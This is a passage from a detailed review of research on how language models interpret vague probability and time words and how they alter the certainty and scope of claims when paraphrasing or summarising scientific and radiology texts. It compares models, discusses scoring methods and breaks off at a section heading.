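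The same study also tested whether a model can turn a number into a word and then recover the number from the word. The researchers gave a model a number, asked for a word to describe it, and then asked in a separate query what number that word represents. Some error is unavoidable, because a model has fewer words than there are numbers. If a model divides the scale into k equal bands, with one word for each, and returns the midpoint of the band, its average error is 25/k, or about 2.8 points with nine words.

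When a percentage was converted to a word and back, GPT-5.5 had the lowest average error, at 4.5 points. GPT-5.4 averaged 5.0 points and returned nine different numbers. Four of the smaller models did no better than always answering 50, which would give an error of about 25 points.

#### When the model has its own view

In ordinary text, a probability word belongs to a claim, and the model may already have an opinion on that claim. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) tested whether models can interpret the word without letting that opinion affect their interpretation. They first showed 94 people sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets" and asked how probable Maria thinks it is. Nobody can tell whether an unknown boss has two pets, so the answers should depend only on "likely". They then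 used claims whose truth people and models could know, such as one about which city is the capital of Peru.

Seven of the ten models tested gave broadly human-like numbers. But the models' answers depended far more than people's did on whether the claim was true. The models gave the same word a higher probability when they believed the claim. The question was always about the speaker's confidence, so the model's own opinion should have made no difference.

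This can affect how a model restates a claim. In an example from June 2024, the researchers gave ChatGPT two short passages with the same structure and asked for a headline for each. In one, scientists thought it "probable" that human activities are the main driver of climate change. In the other, they thought it "probable" that early vaccination increases the chances of autism. In the first headline, scientists "conclude" that humans are the primary driver, while in the second, a study "suggests" a "possible link". When asked, ChatGPT agreed with the first claim and disagreed with the second. Neither headline reports how sure the scientists were, though a reader might welcome a weaker headline about a false claim.

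The study's scoring method is a poor measure of how well a model matches the spread of human answers. A model's answer earns a score equal to the share of people who gave the same number. If 40% of people read a word as 70%, 30% read it as 60% and 30% read it as 80%, a model that always answers 70% scores 0.40, while a model that reproduces the human mixture exactly scores 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.34 on average. Because the method rewards a model for always giving the most popular answer, Belem and colleagues also compared whole distributions.

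#### Words in a model's own answers

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, report much larger gaps. In their results, "very likely" corresponds to a probability of 35.5% for GPT-4o and 85.3% for people. For "almost certain", the figures are 67.7% and 92%. The human figures come from a table of 115 expressions that the researchers compiled from psychology studies.

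The GPT-4o numbers, however, come from how accurate the model was when it used each expression, not from asking it what the expressions mean. The researchers had it answer science questions and say how sure it was, then fitted a number to each expression so that the numbers would predict which answers were correct. If GPT-4o tends to write "very likely" when its answer is wrong, the expression gets a low number, even if the model would translate it as 85% when asked. The results show that a reader who takes GPT-4o's "very likely" literally may trust it too much, but not that the model misreads the phrase in someone else's message.

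The fitted values also look unstable. "Likely" gets 0%, and "can", "reasonable to assume" and "very likely" all get exactly 35.5%. To steady the values of rare expressions, the method pulls similar expressions towards each other, and similarity is measured by shared three-part sequences. If those are sequences of letters, "unlikely" contains every sequence in "likely" and "probable" contains none of them, so the method would pull "likely" more strongly towards its opposite than towards its near-synonym.

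The direct questions in Petridis and colleagues' study are the better evidence of what a model takes a user's "likely" to mean, and models' answers to them differ modestly from people's.

### Times

The meaning of a vague time word depends heavily on the event. People say they "just" brushed their teeth only for minutes afterward, but they can say they "just" got married for weeks after the wedding. Kenneweg, Deigmöller and colleagues (2025), in *A Factorized Probabilistic Model of the Semantics of Vague Temporal Adverbials*, turned this observation into a formula. The formula describes people's judgments and involves no language model, but it shows what a model would have to get right.

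The formula draws on surveys in which people rated sentences such as "Tom had his birthday recently", given that the birthday was one day ago. The surveys covered six events, with 100 people for each, and four expressions: "just", "recently", "some time ago" and "long time ago". The calculation has two steps:

x = Φ(t ÷ s)

fit = exp(−½ × ((x − m) ÷ w)²)

The first step uses the cumulative normal distribution, Φ, to turn the elapsed time, t, into a number between 0.5 and 1, adjusted to the event by a time scale, s. The fitted scale is 935 minutes for brushing teeth and about 4.4 years for marriage. The second step measures how well that number suits the expression, where m is the expression's typical value and w is its tolerance. For "just", m is 0.48 and w is 0.04.

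With these values, "just" has a fit of 0.83 for teeth brushed ten minutes ago and practically zero for teeth brushed a day ago. For a marriage, the fit is 0.79 after a month and 0.02 after a year.

On average, the formula's predictions differ from individual ratings by 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average error is largest for "some time ago", at 0.28. No formula could remove all of this error, because people disagree and one prediction can't match all their ratings.

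TRAVELER tests language models on the same four expressions. Kenneweg and colleagues gave four models, all from 2024, lists of 5 to 100 household events with their dates and times, and asked questions such as "Did Tom just eat risotto in the kitchen?" The 3,300 questions were divided equally among three kinds of time expression. The models averaged 84% accuracy on explicit dates, 58% on references such as "yesterday" and "last month", and 39% on vague expressions.

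The 84% and 39% scores are not directly comparable, because vague questions have no single right answer. The researchers surveyed 50 people for each type of event and used the median rating as the probability that an expression applies. In their example, Tom ate risotto two hours ago and also a week ago. The probability that "a long time ago" applies is 0 for the meal two hours ago and 0.75 for the meal a week ago. A model that answers "yes" to "Did Tom eat risotto in the kitchen a long time ago?" earns 0.75 of a point, and one that answers "no" earns 0.25. Even the best answer earns less than a full point, so some of the gap between the two scores comes from the scoring method.

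The scoring also hides disagreement, because it uses the median of the human answers. If 26 of the 50 people fully accept "recently" and 24 fully reject it, the median is 1, the same as if all 50 had accepted it. The formula also treats events as independent. If Tom had eaten two risottos a week ago, each with a probability of 0.75, "yes" would score 1 − 0.25 × 0.25, or about 0.94. But a person who doesn't think a week is a long time would reject both meals, so the score should stay near 0.75.

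Searching a long list is difficult in itself, and GPT-4's score on vague questions fell by 34 percentage points as the lists grew from 5 events to 100. Llama3-8B, one of the smaller models, had the highest score on vague questions, at 45% against 42% for GPT-4, although GPT-4 did better on the other two groups of questions. TRAVELER shows that these older models answered vague time questions poorly, but it can't separate a misreading of "recently" from a failure to find the right event. It also doesn't measure whether the models' readings vary as people's do.

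### When nobody asks for a number

Almost all of these experiments ask the model to interpret a vague word, which doesn't show whether the model would keep that word when writing. A model that reads "likely" as 70% when asked may still copy "likely" into a summary, and one that understands "a few weeks" as people do may still write "three weeks" in a note. Some tasks require the model to convert the word into a specific amount, such as the requests in *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (2026) to increase a setting "slightly", but a summary or a stored note can keep the user's word.

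In VAQUUM, Wong and colleagues asked models to rate sentences that described an image with a vague quantifier. A model's rating of a sentence was unrelated to the probability it assigned to that sentence when describing the image itself. Judging a vague quantifier and producing one appear to be separate abilities, at least in the models tested, so results about one may not hold for the other.

The two ChatGPT headlines are different because ChatGPT was asked only for a headline and changed the certainty on its own. One headline was more certain than its source and the other was less certain. But the researchers chose them to illustrate a problem, so they can't show how often models make such changes or which direction is more common.

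## Experiments on rewriting hedged sentences

Belem and colleagues gave five models 1,197 sentences to rewrite, to find out how often the models change the certainty of a claim and in which direction. The sentences came from research papers and radiology reports, not from users' messages.

### Sentences, tasks and models

The 397 scientific sentences each report one finding, in fields such as biology, psychology and computer science. They come from SPICED, a dataset that pairs research findings with news coverage of them. The 800 radiology sentences come from chest X-ray reports written at a Boston hospital, from the section that describes what the image shows. An older certainty classifier had rated 400 of these clearly uncertain and 400 clearly certain, so hedged sentences are more common in this sample than in ordinary reports.

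In four separate tasks, each model paraphrased the scientific findings, rewrote them as a New York Times journalist would, paraphrased the radiology sentences, and simplified them for readers without medical training. Every output had to be a single sentence. None of the basic prompts mentioned certainty, but they contained different instructions that could affect it. For the scientific paraphrases, models were told to avoid copying phrases from the original, which discourages them from keeping a hedge such as "our results suggest". For the simplifications, they were told to preserve all clinical information and add no interpretations.

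The five main models were GPT-5.4 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. The first three are the small, cheap members of commercial model families, and the other two are open models that anyone can download.

Qwen3 wrote the radiology paraphrase mentioned earlier, which presented a possible explanation as the established one. The original report noted extra empty space behind the patient's breastbone and listed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease as one of several diagnoses that might account for it. The paraphrase kept both the observation and the disease, so a check that compared only topics would miss the error.

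Other changes involved only one verb. One paper suggested that parents' happiness "may be" strongest when they first have a child, and Gemini changed "may be" to "is". Another paper said that workplace culture "appears to" affect how doctors prescribe antibiotics, and Claude stated the effect as fact.

### How often certainty changed

A second model, the judge, compared each rewrite with its source. The table shows the percentage of rewrites in which the judge flagged any change in certainty, however slight.

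| Model | Average | News rewrite | Scientific paraphrase | Radiology simplification | Radiology paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 30.0 | 44.3 | 37.5 | 12.5 | 25.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 37.5 | 57.7 | 43.1 | 18.2 | 31.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.0 | 74.8 | 48.1 | 20.1 | 29.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 46.7 | 75.3 | 60.2 | 26.8 | 24.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.4 | 69.3 | 64.0 | 26.0 | 38.3 |

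Every model changed certainty more often when writing news than when paraphrasing the same findings. The increase was largest for Claude, at almost 27 percentage points. Claude and Gemini tended to adopt the phrasing of science journalism. According to one source sentence, studies "provide evidence" that growth factors can make certain amputation wounds regenerate. GPT-5.4 nano kept "provide evidence" in its news version, while Claude wrote that "scientists have discovered" the effect.

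Human journalists also change the certainty of findings, so some of the models' changes may be typical of news writing. When Belem and colleagues applied the same judge to the human-written news sentences in SPICED, it found a change in 23.9% of them, about half the rate of the best of the five models. They warn that this is not a controlled comparison. The journalists may have had more context and different goals, and they were not asked to rewrite one isolated sentence. Belem and colleagues also used only pairs that human raters had scored as closely matched, which may have excluded the news sentences that changed a finding most.

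Rates were lower for radiology. Belem and colleagues suggest that models saw many claims like the scientific ones during training and fall back on familiar, more confident phrasing, whereas they have no prior information about a particular patient's chest. The difference may owe as much to the prompts as to the subject, because only the scientific paraphrase prompt discouraged copying and only the simplification prompt asked the model to preserve all the information.

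### Which way it changed

Most of the models made claims more certain (inflation) about 1.5 to 2 times as often as they made them less certain (deflation). These percentages are averages over the two tasks in each field:

| Model | Science: inflated | Science: deflated | Radiology: inflated | Radiology: deflated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 19.0 | 21.9 | 14.4 | 4.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.5 | 24.2 | 16.0 | 8.6 |
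| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 42.9 | 24.8 | 15.5 | 10.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 33.4 | 17.0 | 16.1 | 8.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 33.5 | 33.1 | 12.3 | 19.9 |

GPT-5.4 nano and Llama inflated and deflated scientific text about equally often. Llama was the only one of the five models that deflated radiology sentences more often than it inflated them.

The Llama result may depend on the judge. When Belem and colleagues rescored the radiology paraphrases with the older classifier, it found inflation in 11.8% of Llama's outputs and deflation in 1.2%. The classifier isn't a fully independent check, because the researchers had used it to select the radiology sentences. GPT-5.4 nano's balance on scientific text is better supported, since the classifier also found similar numbers of inflations and deflations there.

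Averaging the two scientific tasks hides a difference between them. Across the five models, plain paraphrase inflated 26.7% of findings and deflated about 24%, which is close to balanced. News rewriting deflated about the same share but inflated 39.7%. Most of the bias toward certainty in the scientific results therefore comes from the request for a news sentence. Radiology involved no such request, but four of the five models still inflated more than they deflated.

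*Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) cautions that confident language alone doesn't establish that a claim is overstated. For example, one paper said "we show" that a single meal had a lasting impact, and Gemini's paraphrase said that the analysis "proves" it. Whether "proves" is too strong depends on the experiment, but readers of the paraphrase can't tell that the original wording was weaker.

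### Checks on simpler explanations

#### Floor and ceiling effects

Rewriting can't make a heavily hedged sentence much less certain or a flat assertion much more certain. If a sample contained mostly hedged sentences, even random changes would increase certainty more than they reduced it.

To test this, Belem and colleagues had the judge compare the source sentences with one another and ranked them by certainty. They then compared the least certain quarter with the most certain. If the changes were random, models should raise the certainty of the least certain sentences about as often as they lower the certainty of the most certain ones.

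On scientific text, every model except GPT-5.4 nano inflated 50% to 75% of the least certain sentences. The models deflated 20% to 50% of the most certain ones. In radiology, the models generally inflated 25% to 30% of the least certain sentences and deflated fewer than 16% of the most certain. Llama was again the exception in both fields. Claude and Gemini also inflated about 20% of the scientific sentences already among the most certain, so a lack of room at the ends of the scale can't fully explain the imbalance.

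#### Length

Shorter outputs were more likely to be inflated, perhaps because models drop hedges to shorten sentences. But news rewriting still increased inflation after the researchers controlled for length, similarity of meaning and the model used. In the news task, several models also inflated 45% to 55% of the rewrites whose length was within one word of the original.

A separate experiment shows that models can drop hedges even when they make a text much longer. In *The Slop Paradox*, Ansari (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite 450 chest X-ray reports in three ways and used a list of uncertainty phrases to count hedges before and after. Only 94 of the original reports contained any of the listed phrases. Summaries for a patient's medical record were about a third shorter than the originals and lost 43.7% of the hedging on average. Versions in a standard clinical format were 4.6 times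 as long but lost 32.3%, and teaching examples were 3.7 times as long and lost 26.4%.

In the longer versions, at least half of the hedged reports lost no hedging, so the averages come from a minority that lost a lot. Ansari's count is rough. It includes "may represent" but not "may reflect", so replacing the first with the second would count as a loss. A new hedge anywhere in the longer text can also offset one that the model deleted, which would hide a real loss.

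#### Random word choice

Language models usually choose each word partly at random from the likely candidates, so inflation could in principle come from this randomness. Belem and colleagues therefore repeated the scientific tasks with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next word.

Distortion rose by 9% to 20%, depending on the model, and most of the additional changes were inflation. Reducing randomness, a common way to make a model's output more predictable, made this problem worse.

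#### The model's own opinion

The ChatGPT headlines about climate change and vaccines suggested that a model might strengthen claims it agrees with and weaken claims it doubts. Belem and colleagues tested this on the scientific findings. They asked each model whether it supported or opposed each claim and how sure it was, combined the answers into one score, and compared that score with the direction and size of the change in the model's rewrite.

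The correlation between a model's agreement with a claim and the rise in certainty was weak, at about −0.1, so agreement doesn't explain the general pattern. It could still matter for claims that models have strong views about, such as a link between vaccines and autism. Many of the SPICED findings are narrow, such as one about walnuts and gene expression in tumors, and a model may have no firm opinion on them. The researchers leave open whether the cause is writing conventions that models learn from their training text or later training on people's preferences.

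### Paraphrasing a paraphrase

Text often passes through a model more than once, as when someone uses AI to summarise an email that a colleague had already polished with AI. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) tested this by having models repeatedly rephrase 30 news documents while trying to preserve their full meaning. The wording and meaning drifted from the originals quickly, and fastest when three different models took turns. The study didn't measure changes in how certain the text sounded.

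Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase a sentence and then paraphrase its own output, up to five times. They compared every version with the original sentence, not with the previous version.

For scientific findings, most of the change happened in the first paraphrase, and the rates then levelled off. Radiology sentences kept gaining certainty with further paraphrasing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had inflated the certainty of 20% of them after one paraphrase and 40% after five, and the reported increases across models were 13 to 20 points. Deflation rates barely changed and stayed under 15% for every model except Llama.

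A sentence can lose its hedge gradually. In one chain of rewrites, the wording about tiny pleural effusions (fluid around the lungs) changed from "could be" to "may be present" and then to "are present". The first step changes almost nothing, so someone comparing each version only with the previous one might not notice a problem until the last step. Sentences that had become more certain than the original rarely returned to its level of certainty.

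Radiology sentences may drift for longer because they contain more hedges to lose. The researchers counted 4.84 uncertainty markers per 100 words in the radiology sources and 1.54 in the scientific ones. They say this is consistent with the explanation but does not prove it, since the two kinds of text differ in many other ways.

The drift slows down. If each paraphrase had inflated 20% of the sentences not yet inflated, and none had reverted, the total after five would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. But half of the radiology sentences were chosen because they already sounded certain, so an overall rate of 40% could include most of the sentences that had much room to become more certain.

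### Larger models

The five main models are mostly small, so Belem and colleagues also tested larger versions from three of the families. For each field they used the task with the highest distortion, which was news rewriting for science and paraphrase for radiology. The deflation figures here are the totals minus the published inflation rates.

| Model | News: inflated | News: deflated | Radiology: inflated | Radiology: deflated |
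|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 23.2 | 21.1 | 20.8 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 15.1 | 24.4 | 9.8 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 31.0 | 16.2 | 2.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.6 | 25.2 | 19.9 | 9.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1 | 26.7 | 11.4 | 15.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7 | 24.0 | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 48.6 | 26.7 | 14.8 | 9.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9 | 19.6 | 15.5 | 3.1 |

In the news task, total distortion fell from 74.8% for Claude Haiku to 55.7% for Claude Opus, and from 75.3% to 69.5% between the two Gemini models. It was no lower for the full GPT-5.4 (46.1%) than for GPT-5.4 nano (44.3%). In radiology, size made no consistent difference. GPT-5.4 mini had the lowest total in both tasks, at 39.5% in news and 11.1% in radiology.

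The direction of the changes also varied, so the results don't fit a simple rule that language models exaggerate. When writing news, GPT-5.4 weakened scientific findings about twice as often as it strengthened them, while Gemini 3.5 Flash strengthened them more often than it weakened them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 weakened radiology sentences somewhat more often than it strengthened them.

GPT-5.4 mini also judged the rewrites in these experiments, so it may have favored its own. The older classifier also gave it a lower rate than GPT-5.4 nano in both tasks, which makes favoritism a less likely explanation, though the classifier's gap in the news task was only 1.5 points.

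### Whole documents

Belem and colleagues extended the tests to 500 research abstracts and the full findings sections of 800 radiology reports. They used only abstracts from 2020 because people had probably written these without AI. The models paraphrased each abstract and summarised its main finding in one sentence. They also paraphrased and simplified the reports.

The five main models changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims in abstracts and 2% to 5% of the sentences in radiology reports, much lower rates than for single sentences. In abstracts, inflation was 3.1 to 11.3 times as common as deflation, a stronger bias than in the single-sentence tests. In radiology reports, the ratio ranged from 0.9 for Llama to 4.6 for Claude.

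Part of the drop in radiology occurs because the single-sentence test deliberately included 400 uncertain sentences, while most sentences in a full report are plain descriptions with no hedge. The document rates also count claims or sentences rather than documents. If an abstract makes four claims and a model has a 20% chance of changing each one independently, the chance that at least one changes is 59%. The document rates are also less certain, because humans validated the judge only on single sentences.

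Another experiment on clinical documents found far more distortion. *Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on 1,200 excerpts and reports from discharge summaries, radiology and pathology. A program identified 9,184 places where a phrase such as "possible" or "cannot exclude" qualified a medical condition, and sorted the phrases into five levels. The models then wrote either a summary for the next clinician or a plain-language version for the patient.

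The models often dropped conditions. When they kept one, they preserved its level of uncertainty in 34% to 46% of cases, turned it into a definite statement in 38% to 45%, and added uncertainty in about 2% or less. Patient versions preserved the original level of uncertainty less often than clinician summaries did. This difference is worrying because patients are less able to check a confident statement against the evidence.

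These rates are hard to compare with the 2% to 5% from Belem and colleagues for several reasons. Du and colleagues looked only at conditions that had one of the listed phrases attached, and they favored documents with a wide mix of uncertainty levels. About 35% of the phrases were clear denials, such as "no evidence of", rather than hedges. Two reviewers with medical backgrounds also found that the program had extracted the phrase and condition correctly only 82% of the time. Both studies still found that changes in clinical text mostly went toward certainty.

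### Asking the model to preserve certainty

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to keep the original certainty. Belem and colleagues added three instructions, one after another, to the scientific prompts: preserve the meaning, don't hallucinate, and preserve the degree of certainty. With all three, average distortion fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrase and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news.

In the paraphrase task, the first two instructions reduced inflation only slightly, from 26.7% to 24.6%. Adding the third brought it down to 19.4%. Deflation fell less, from about 24% to 21%, so the two rates ended up nearly equal. That balance is of little help to someone who needs one accurate sentence, since an error in either direction makes the sentence wrong. Some of the remaining inflation and deflation, 40% combined, may be differences that only the judge would detect, especially since the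 prompt still told models to avoid copying phrases. But the judge raised relatively few false alarms in its controlled test, so such differences probably don't account for most of the changes.

Du and colleagues also tried a more careful prompt, instructing the models to rely only on the source, add no new diagnoses, and keep hedged statements hedged. The share of conditions that kept their level of uncertainty rose from 43–46% to 56–63% in clinician summaries and from 34–39% to 43–48% in patient versions. Even with this prompt, the models turned 24–40% of the conditions they retained into definite statements.

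Models don't seem to make these changes simply because they misunderstand the hedges. When Du and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Flash one phrase at a time and asked how certain it was, the model chose the right level 78% of the time. It had more trouble telling "probable" from "possible" than telling either from a clear denial, but that wouldn't explain why it so often removed the uncertainty entirely.

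Belem and colleagues propose either comparing each rewrite with its source and rejecting it if the certainty has changed, or training models on examples that preserve certainty. They didn't test either approach.

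## Experiments on summarising scientific papers

When a model summarises a whole paper, it can change how a claim is stated, as it can when rewriting one sentence, but it also leaves out details. Details such as "in this trial" or "over 26 weeks" often limit a finding, so a summary that omits them can keep every hedge and still claim more than its source. The experiments described here used published documents, not users' own messages.

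### An early test with GPT-4

Kolagar and Zarcone (2024), in *Aligning Uncertainty*, made an early attempt to trace uncertainty from a source into its summary. They collected 150 articles from an education news site and a self-help blog, and had GPT-4 summarise each one in at most 200 words. They then labeled uncertain words and phrases in both texts on two tiers. The lexical tier records the grammatical form, such as a verb or an adverb phrase. The semantic tier records one of five kinds of uncertainty:

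- epistemic, about what is known ("It may be raining")
- dynamic, a category that includes necessity ("I have to go")
- doxastic, about someone's beliefs ("He believes that the Earth is flat")
- investigation, about a question under study ("We examined the role of" a protein)
- condition ("If it rains, we'll stay in")

GPT-4 did the labeling. Two linguists checked its labels for 15 articles and found only 58.8% correct. GPT-4 then revised its labels using the linguists' corrections as a guide, and about 80% were correct in two articles the linguists had not corrected.

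For each labeled passage in a summary, a program found the most similar passage in the article and checked whether both expressed the same kind of uncertainty. They did for 67% of the labels in the summaries. In the other direction, the 865 matching labels in the articles corresponded to only 426 in the summaries, or 49%.

Less than half of the uncertainty may have been lost, because a good summary merges repeated statements. The summaries contained about 2.7 uncertain expressions per 100 words, compared with about 1.5 in the articles. The method also can't detect a change in strength. If a summary replaced "may" with "probably", the program would record a match because both words count as epistemic. The scheme also leaves out softeners such as "generally" and vague attributions such as "some note that", which a summary might easily drop.

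### Three ways to broaden a finding

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, looked at scope instead, meaning how widely a finding is said to apply. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, 4,300 of them based on abstracts and 600 on full medical articles. Half of the 200 abstracts came from medical journals such as the *Lancet* and half from multidisciplinary journals such as *Nature*. Two researchers coded every original and every summary for three kinds of broad claim. These are real examples of each shift:

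| Shift | Original | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Specific group to generic | Disinformation had "strong detrimental effects on participants' climate change beliefs" | Disinformation "significantly undermines individuals' beliefs in climate change" |
| Past to present tense | Drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" early heartbeats | Coffee "does not significantly increase" them |
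| Description to recommendation | Findings "have immediate implications for government communicators" | Communicators "should consider" more formal designs |

The paper describes the first shift as one from a quantified claim to a generic, which has no quantifier. But the original sentence in the climate example has no number or quantifier. It limits the claim to the study's participants, and the summary removes that limit.

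A single summary can remove several limits. One abstract concluded that weekly doses of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo through 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. Its summary dropped the dose, the placebo and the 26 weeks, and added the word "safe", which wasn't in the original conclusion.

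The coding was fairly reliable. A third researcher coded 100 of the texts without knowing which came from models, and agreement ranged from 0.79 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect. People agree more easily on verb tense than on how certain a sentence sounds.

The three categories overlap, however, because generics are by definition in the present tense. Peters and Chin-Yee publish a breakdown by type of shift for four of the older models. For every model and prompt in it, the number of summaries counted as newly broad equals the number that moved from past to present tense. At least for these models, the headline measure in effect tests whether a text states any result in the present tense.

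Shifts to generics were the most common in that breakdown. When simply asked for a summary, GPT-4 Turbo introduced generics in 51 of 200 summaries, the present tense in 41 and recommendations in 5. Generics can outnumber tense shifts because an abstract that already has one present-tense claim can still gain its first generic. But when the prompt asked for accuracy, GPT-3.5 Turbo introduced the present tense slightly more often than generics.

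### How often models broadened a finding

Peters and Chin-Yee tested the six newer models on the 100 medical abstracts in March 2025. They tried up to three prompts: a plain request, one with an instruction to take a deep breath and work step by step, and one with an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies. The table shows how many of the 100 summaries contained a broad conclusion when the abstract had none.

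| Model | Plain | Step by step | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71 | 57 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 | 58 | 61 |
| DeepSeek | 29 | 51 | 67 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 | 26 | 8 |

According to the paper's abstract, the three worst models overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. These are net figures across the three prompts. With the plain prompt, for example, DeepSeek broadened 29 conclusions and narrowed 3, which gives 26%.

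Only 20 of the 100 abstracts contained a broad conclusion, so models could broaden 80 and narrow 20. Llama broadened 71 of the 80 (89%). With the same prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet broadened 14 of the 80 (18%) and narrowed 3 of the 20 (15%), so its changes show little sign of a bias in either direction.

None of the Claude models' summaries differed significantly from the original abstracts. But with the plain prompt, their net increase on the medical abstracts rose from −1 for Claude 2 to 11 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 20 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Llama's rose from 31 for version 2 to 69 for version 3.3. The Llama comparison is the best evidence that newer models did worse, because the researchers ran both versions with the same settings. They used most of the other newer models through chat websites, whose settings are not public.

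### Comparison with expert summaries

Peters and Chin-Yee used summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, where medical experts summarise new research for clinicians, as a human benchmark. They took 100 clinical articles with a *Journal Watch* summary and collected six sets of model summaries of the same articles. Four sets came from versions of GPT-4, one from ChatGPT-4o and one from DeepSeek.

The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they contained a broad conclusion. According to the paper, the models' summaries were "nearly five times more likely" than the experts' to contain one. This phrase is based on an odds ratio of 4.85 (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If, hypothetically, 40% of expert summaries had a broad conclusion, the odds would be 0.67. Multiplying them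 by 4.85 gives 3.23, which corresponds to 76% of summaries, a large increase but less than double the experts' share.

The pooled ratio also combines models with very different results. Converted from the published estimates, the odds ratios are about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. The comparison included no Claude model, although Claude had done best on the abstracts. *Journal Watch* is also a demanding benchmark. Peters and Chin-Yee point out that writers in university press offices may have stronger incentives to exaggerate than its writers do.

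### Is the abstract a fair standard?

Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, objects that the study counts any inference beyond an abstract's wording as an error, even though abstracts are brief and cautious by design. Scientists routinely generalise further in their discussion sections, and readers expect a summary to explain what a finding means. Grawitch concludes that the study can't distinguish exaggeration from ordinary scientific inference, because it has no test for which inferences are reasonable.

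Peters and Chin-Yee had already conceded part of this. They say that broad claims can be warranted and useful. They tested whether summaries were faithful to the text, and they say they did not assess whether the evidence supported those claims. They argue that if a user asks only for a summary, any departure from the scope of the original is a fault in the output.

The evidence that abstracts are unusually cautious is mixed. Only 20 of the 100 medical abstracts contained a broad conclusion, but 88 of the 100 from multidisciplinary journals did. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026), an open OpenAI model rated how strongly papers stated their main result in different sections. Outside the social sciences and humanities, claims tended to be stronger in the abstract than in the discussion. These are a model's ratings of strength,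 which is not quite the same as scope, but they don't fit the idea that the abstract is always the most restrained part of a paper. The test on full articles compared the models' summaries with the articles themselves, and the odds of a broad conclusion were still 6.7 times as high in the summaries.

A change of tense also affects how readers understand a finding. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 18 research conclusions to 432 people and two models, varying only the wording. Respondents rated how widely each finding applied on a five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people". Past-tense versions scored 0.36 points lower than generics on average, and hedged versions 0.30 points lower. Psychologists and biomedical researchers read generics more narrowly than laypeople did, so a scientist may not notice how broad a summary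 sounds to the public.

Grawitch's objection works well for the coffee sentence, since most readers would assume that a trial of coffee drinkers is evidence about coffee today. It is much weaker for dulaglutide, where a doctor might need the missing dose and duration. The study counts each case as one overgeneralisation, so its rates don't measure the share of summaries that would mislead someone.

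### Tests on newer models

The ten models are now old, and no published study appears to have repeated the full test on models released in 2026. Grawitch used the three prompts to have ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarise Peters and Chin-Yee's paper, and the broad claims did not reliably appear in the summaries. Grawitch calls this anecdotal, and a test on one paper can't show how often a model makes such changes.

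Peters and colleagues asked people, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 how best to report a statistically significant, medium-sized effect. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic, "XYZ is an effective treatment", in 52% of its answers, compared with 6% of people. Most people (64%) chose "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", as did DeepSeek in 56% of its answers. ChatGPT-5 often defended the generic as confident and easy for non-experts to use. The question was about preferred wording, though, so a model might still copy a source's wording when it summarises.

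*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) studies a related problem in systems that search the web and write reports with citations. Its method comes closer to testing whether a claim is warranted. For each conclusion in a report, one model searches the cited documents for supporting evidence, and another searches them for evidence that limits or contradicts the conclusion. A judge then scores the conclusion from 1 (faithful to the evidence) to 5. One report stated that a training technique "fundamentally resolves" a problem, but the cited evidence shows that the technique only reduces it.

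The researchers treat a score of 3 or more as a materially overstated conclusion. On the largest of their four sets of questions, 27% of conclusions reached that level for GPT 5.6 Sol, 29% for GPT 5.6 Luna, 52% for Claude Opus 5.5, 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. These rates may be too high, because a human annotator agreed with only 62% of the judge's scores of 3 or more.

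This isn't a replication of Peters and Chin-Yee's experiment, because they gave each model the text to summarise. These systems drew on many documents, and Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited and Sonnet 5 only 2%. They may therefore have overstated some conclusions because they never received the text that stated the limits.

The results cast doubt on Peters and Chin-Yee's advice to prefer Claude for scientific summaries. Both Claude models overstated conclusions roughly twice as often as the GPT 5.6 models. When Belem and colleagues tested whole abstracts, Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the certainty of 21.0% of claims, compared with 11.3% for GPT-5.4 nano.

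### Why accuracy prompts and temperature gave opposite results

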